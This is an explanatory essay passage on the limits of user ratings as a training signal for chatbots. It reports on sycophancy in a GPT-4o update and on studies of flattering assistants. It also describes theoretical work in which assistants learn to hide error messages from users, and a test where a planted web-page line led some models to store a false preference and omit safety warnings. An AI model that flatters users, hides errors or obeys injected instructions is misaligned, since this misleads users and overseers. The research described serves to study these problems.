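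Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. If a participant says she stopped taking a patient's drinking into account because she came to see addiction as an illness, that is a reason to follow her later answers, whereas tiredness would be a reason not to. But the viewer who has got used to clips could honestly say she likes them, and it might not occur to her that she used to want something better.

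## Chatbot users who approve or say nothing

Chatbot users can sincerely approve of something that serves them badly, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models that ran ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

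During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the new signal had probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

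Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have resolved the disagreement. It followed the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

A user rates an answer when she reads it, which may be too early to know whether it was good. If ChatGPT tells her that her plan to leave her job is brilliant, she may press thumbs-up that evening. If the plan later fails, she is unlikely to change her rating. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should catch some regrets, though the viewer who got used to worse films would report long-term satisfaction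 too.

### How users rated risky conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared users' ratings of conversations with Claude against whether those conversations risked leaving the user with false beliefs or value judgements that weren't really hers, or leading her to act in ways that didn't fit her values. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One AI model screened 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, and a stronger model graded those that remained on each risk, from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

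Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried some moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software. In a typical case, a user asked repeatedly whether her partner was manipulating her, and Claude answered confidently, though it had only her account of him. In other cases, Claude wrote whole messages to partners or relatives, and users apparently sent them unchanged.

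The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, the user seemed to have acted against her own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say, roughly, that it hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. In 0.048%, the user had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and sometimes acted on it. Most of these users expressed no regret, because they still believed it.

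The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate:

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had judged or acted against her own values | Lower |

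The last row is unsurprising, since the researchers often recognised these cases by the user's regret, and someone who regrets a conversation is unlikely to praise it. The row above it matters more, because users who were misled by a conversation were more pleased with it than the average user was with theirs. Their approval therefore did not show that they had avoided being misled.

It is harder to say whether the risky behaviour caused the high ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who ask a chatbot for verdicts on their relationships may just rate generously. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may have a stable wish to defer to an AI. But their method misses regret unless the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it. Someone who sent the message, lost a friend and never mentioned it to Claude looks the same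 in the data as someone who was happy with the result.

Training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore encourage such answers, but companies don't have to use the ratings unprocessed. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts that invited risky replies. For each prompt, they selected the answer the model scored highest from up to 32 candidates. Selecting from more candidates barely changed the share of risky answers, so the reward model didn't reproduce the apparent bias of the ratings, but it didn't discourage the behaviour either.

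### Choosing the flattering chatbot

An experiment can compare approval of different answers more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults discussed a personal problem with three versions of a chatbot. One affirmed whatever the person thought, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. The versions were unlabelled and appeared in random order, and each conversation lasted three turns. Participants then chose the version they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

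People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than those who chose another version to say that their favourite gave the most useful advice. This was a reason people could give for their choice, not a rating of the advice itself. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

The choice is good evidence of what participants preferred at the time. They had tried the alternatives, which most chatbot users have not done, and wanting to feel understood is not a mistake. The choice is weaker evidence of what they would stand by on reflection, because after three turns they did not know how the advice would work out. Also, 227 of the 500 participants preferred something else, so a company that gave everyone the majority's choice would be giving those people flattery they had not chosen.

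In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had up to twelve conversations over three weeks about things they were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship. Users of the flattering version found the conversations more helpful than other users did, and felt better after them. But by the end they were a little less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people.

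That difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. Still, a rating button would miss this kind of downside. A user who presses thumbs-up after each of twelve pleasant conversations is rating them accurately, but nobody has asked her about her friends, and she may not connect those conversations with her friendships.

### What users write next

Most users never press a rating button, so researchers have looked for feedback in what people write next. A user who replies "Could you label the y-axis?" implies that the first chart was not quite what she wanted. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such replies in two public collections of conversations. It counted a message as feedback if the user praised the answer, called it wrong, asked for clarification or rephrased the request.

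Feedback was very common by this broad definition. In 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday exchanges with a free chatbot, 30 of the 34 second messages from users contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Nearly all of it was negative. But every conversation had at least two messages from the user, so the count leaves out anyone who asked one question and left. People with a complaint also have a reason to keep writing, which may be why longer conversations contain so many complaints.

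Finding feedback automatically is difficult. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. In the other collection, many of the prompts that led to praise came from people who were trying to get a model to break its rules and encouraged it when it complied. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore train it to comply with such requests.

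Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and trained two small models on the results. Training on the rewrites that used complaints did better in three of four comparisons on a set of 80 short questions, but worse in all four on longer and harder questions. In the most extreme case, using the complaints raised a model's score on the short questions from 5.77 to 6.32 out of 10 and lowered its score on the hard ones from 51.7 to 31.8 out of 100.

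Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, find more fault with the scoring of revised answers than with the complaints. They had two models revise answers that had drawn real user complaints, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one 53% and 26%. Another AI model then compared pairs in which only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose that revision in only 34% of the larger model's pairs and 54% of the smaller one's. It seemed to reward improvements in style and overlook the correction.

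This casts some doubt on the negative results of Liu and colleagues, who also relied on AI judges, but it doesn't overturn them. The newer study revised single answers and didn't train any models. Its automatic check of whether a revision had fixed a real user's problem agreed only weakly with human annotators (a score of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, in a parallel test with errors the researchers had planted. In that test, even telling the models only that something was wrong helped them find the error.

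A complaint doesn't always mean that an answer was bad, either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded about half of the real complaints because they applied only to the person who made them. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating her own preference, and the first recipe may have been good.

### When the conversation simply ends

Methods like these judge an answer by the user's next message, so they can't judge the last answer in any conversation. Suppose the retired bus driver asks a chatbot whether her landlord is allowed to turn off the heating at nine. It says yes, and she closes the chat. She may have learned what she wanted to know, or she may have found the answer useless and phoned a friend. She may have gone to answer the door and forgotten about the chat. She may also have believed an answer that was wrong.

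Suppose 1,000 people ask such questions, with these invented results:

| Answer | People | Leave without replying | Write again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 700 | 420 | 280 |
| Bad, and the user can tell | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Bad, but the user can't tell | 180 | 108 | 72 |

Of the 588 people who leave, 420 (71%) had a good answer. The figure was 70% before anyone left, so leaving is almost no evidence that the answer was good. The table is based on the assumptions that people who can't tell an answer is bad behave like people with a good one, and that half of those who can tell don't bother to say so.

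A better design could change the second assumption. If complaining took no effort and everyone who noticed a bad answer complained, 528 people would say nothing, and 80% of them would have had a good answer. The other 108 would have had a bad answer and still say nothing, because they didn't notice it was bad. The corrections for missing feedback in recommender systems don't help with these users either, because those methods estimate what a user thought of an answer, and these users thought well of it.

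An engineer might instead treat a user's staying as the sign of approval. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had a chatbot favour messages that were likely to get a reply or prolong the conversation. Human annotators judged that some of these signals improved the chatbot's messages overall, but the signals also tended to make it more controversial or unfriendly. The signal based on replies produced the most controversial messages, perhaps because provoked people write back. A signal that combined long conversations with signs of joy cut controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%. Both staying and leaving can therefore be good or bad signs.

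### Faults the user cannot see

Making complaints easier can't help people who don't know that anything is wrong. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when engineers train a system on the judgements of people who see only part of what it did. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and the user reads the log, but the assistant can hide error messages. A log without errors might then mean that nothing went wrong or that the assistant hid the errors.

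In their model, the user compares what she believes happened. Let $o$ and $o'$ be two logs, $G$ the true value of a course of events, and $E[G\mid o]$ the value she expects after reading log $o$. She prefers the first log with probability

$$P(o\succ o')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left(E[G\mid o]-E[G\mid o']\right)}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ again means more reliable choices. This is the usual formula for comparisons, with her expectations in place of the true values.

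Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 2 to her and a failed one −1, and that $\beta$ is 1. Both installations failed, but only the first log shows the error. She thinks an installation with a clean log has an 80% chance of working, so she values it at $0.8\times 2-0.2\times 1=1.4$. She prefers the one with the clean log 92% of the time, whereas a fully informed user would choose each one half the time because both failed. If engineers train the assistant on many choices like hers, it learns to hide errors.

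Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system comes to look better than it is. They call a second failure overjustification, meaning that the system accepts a worse result in order to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering the log with needless detail. They prove that, under certain conditions, a system trained this way will show at least one of these failures if it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

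If engineers knew exactly what the user believes about each log, they could sometimes correct for this, but in other cases even unlimited feedback would leave her true values uncertain. If the user reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves, engineers would not need to correct for it, because she would know how often a task with a clean log has failed, but few people know this about their software.

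Users can also fail to notice what an answer leaves out. Many assistants now store notes about their users and apply them to later questions. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 100 everyday questions, each with an answer key listing the facts a person would need to decide. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to set up a generator out of the rain, and she needs to know that the exhaust can poison her.

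When the memory held only the relevant facts about the user, 4% to 16% of answers left out at least one critical item, depending on the model. When it also recorded that she preferred short, simple answers, the range rose to between 12% and 64%. Most answers from most of the models still contained what the user needed. But 78% to 96% of the critical omissions, depending on the model, came with no sign that anything was missing.

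The user had asked for a short answer and got one. If asked, she would probably say, sincerely, that she liked it. Her approval would confirm that she preferred short answers, but not that she preferred to go without the warning, because she didn't know there was one. A short answer could also have included the warning. The model with the most omissions kept a warning about distance from the house in a 23-word answer.

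In some tests, Cahyono planted the preference in a web page that the models were asked to summarise. The page contained a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Two of the five models always saved this as the user's own preference, and then left out something critical in 84% and 93% of later answers. When a question depended on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, these two models picked an option without explaining the trade-off 80% and 95% of the time, which they had never done with neutral memory. Two other models ignored the planted line almost entirely.

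These results come from a single author, and AI models wrote the questions and graded the answers. The two graders agreed on 82% of the critical items, and Cahyono counted an omission only if both flagged it. The exact rates probably depend a good deal on which items the answer key marks as critical. The comparison within each model is more reliable, since only the stored notes changed.

### Faults that every answer shares

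Raters may also see a fault clearly and have no way to report it. The Bradley–Terry formula behind reward models depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose a rater compares two good explanations of a tenancy law, worth 2 and 1 to her, and then two harmful ones, worth −3 and −4 because one is slightly clearer. The better answer leads by one point in both pairs, so the formula gives the same 73% chance that she picks it. Her recorded choices would not show that both answers in the second pair were harmful.

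Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve this. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that even if engineers knew the exact probability of every choice, they could recover the values only up to an added constant. For example, subtracting 5 from the value of every answer would not change any of the predicted choices.

The constant doesn't matter for training if the rater sees a good answer among the alternatives, because training depends only on which answer is better. But if every answer about the generator leaves out the exhaust, she can never choose one that mentions it, and the reward model learns to favour the best-written answer that leaves it out. The constant also matters to anyone deciding whether to release a system, because a rater can pick the better of two options without approving of either, as Jayamma did when she took the low-paid job over no job.

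One remedy is to include an option with a known value. If raters could also choose "no answer", counted as 0, they would choose the answer worth 2 over it 88% of the time and the answer worth −3 only 5% of the time, which would distinguish the two pairs. Raters could also mark an answer as harmful without comparing it to anything. Both remedies need raters who can recognise the fault, so neither would help with a warning that nobody knows is missing.

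### Relying less on approval

Some proposed remedies still rely on feedback but collect it differently. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction, and having assistants check in with users from time to time. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. That gives the testers who thought something felt off more say than they had in April 2025.

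Others change what the assistant does before the user reacts. Cahyono tried a one-line instruction telling models to keep critical information and to say when they had left out details. Silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but much of the information was still missing. One model still left out something critical in 58% of answers, down from 68%, though it usually disclosed the omission. A second method restored more of the content in four of the five models. The model first listed what the user must know, using the user's question and the facts of her situation but not the notes on her anxiety or her taste for brevity, and then wrote a simple answer.

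Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its social role, so a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with its user's preferences. They argue that preferences change and depend on context, which makes them a poor target for a system that people use for almost everything. Human professions already have somewhat similar standards. A pharmacist warns a customer that two medicines don't mix, whether or not he likes hearing it, and nobody judges her work only by customer satisfaction.

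In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman and colleagues call for richer models of what people value. As Sharma and colleagues describe their argument, neither a ranking of options nor a loose written description has enough structure to represent a person's values. A ranking records that the bus driver chose the short answer, while a richer model might record that she values being able to deal with her landlord herself and prefers short answers because long ones tire her eyes. An assistant with that record would have reason to mention a rule on minimum temperatures, and to do it in one sentence. But somebody still has to find out what she values, and if they ask her, adapted preferences and politeness can distort those answers too.

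### Who decides what users ought to value?

All these proposals face an objection. If a user's approval no longer settles whether an answer is good, someone else has to decide. A company that overrides its users' ratings may say it is protecting their considered values when it is imposing its own. An adult who has read the alternatives and still wants a flattering chatbot may reasonably resent being told what she would prefer if she reflected more.

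Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for theirs, however kindly, risks causing the same harm the study tries to measure. They also say that deferring to someone is not in itself a problem. Yet they had to decide which conversations went too far, and they used written criteria and an AI model to do it. A single conversation often can't show whether someone who asks "should I leave him?" is handing over her judgement or wants a second opinion before she makes up her mind.

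A company that trains a chatbot on users' approval still decides which signals to count and how much weight to give each. It counts a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of an answer, but not regret six months later. Users have no more say in these decisions than in a written standard, and they have a harder time finding out what was decided.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people an AI system affects should negotiate and agree on its standards. This is better than leaving the standards to the company, and it doesn't require everyone to share values. But most of a chatbot's users would never attend the negotiation, and whoever runs it would have to interpret their absence. The bus driver's silence about chatbot rules would be no easier to interpret than her silence about the heating.

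The objection is also stronger against some standards than others. A rule that an assistant must not hide an error, or must say when it has left out a warning, doesn't depend on a view about how anyone should live. If the assistant tells the bus driver that it has left out the rules on minimum temperatures, she can decide whether to ask for them. A rule that it should encourage her to stand up to her landlord would be much harder to defend, because she may have good reasons for leaving him alone that the assistant probably doesn't know about, such as a lease that is due for renewal.
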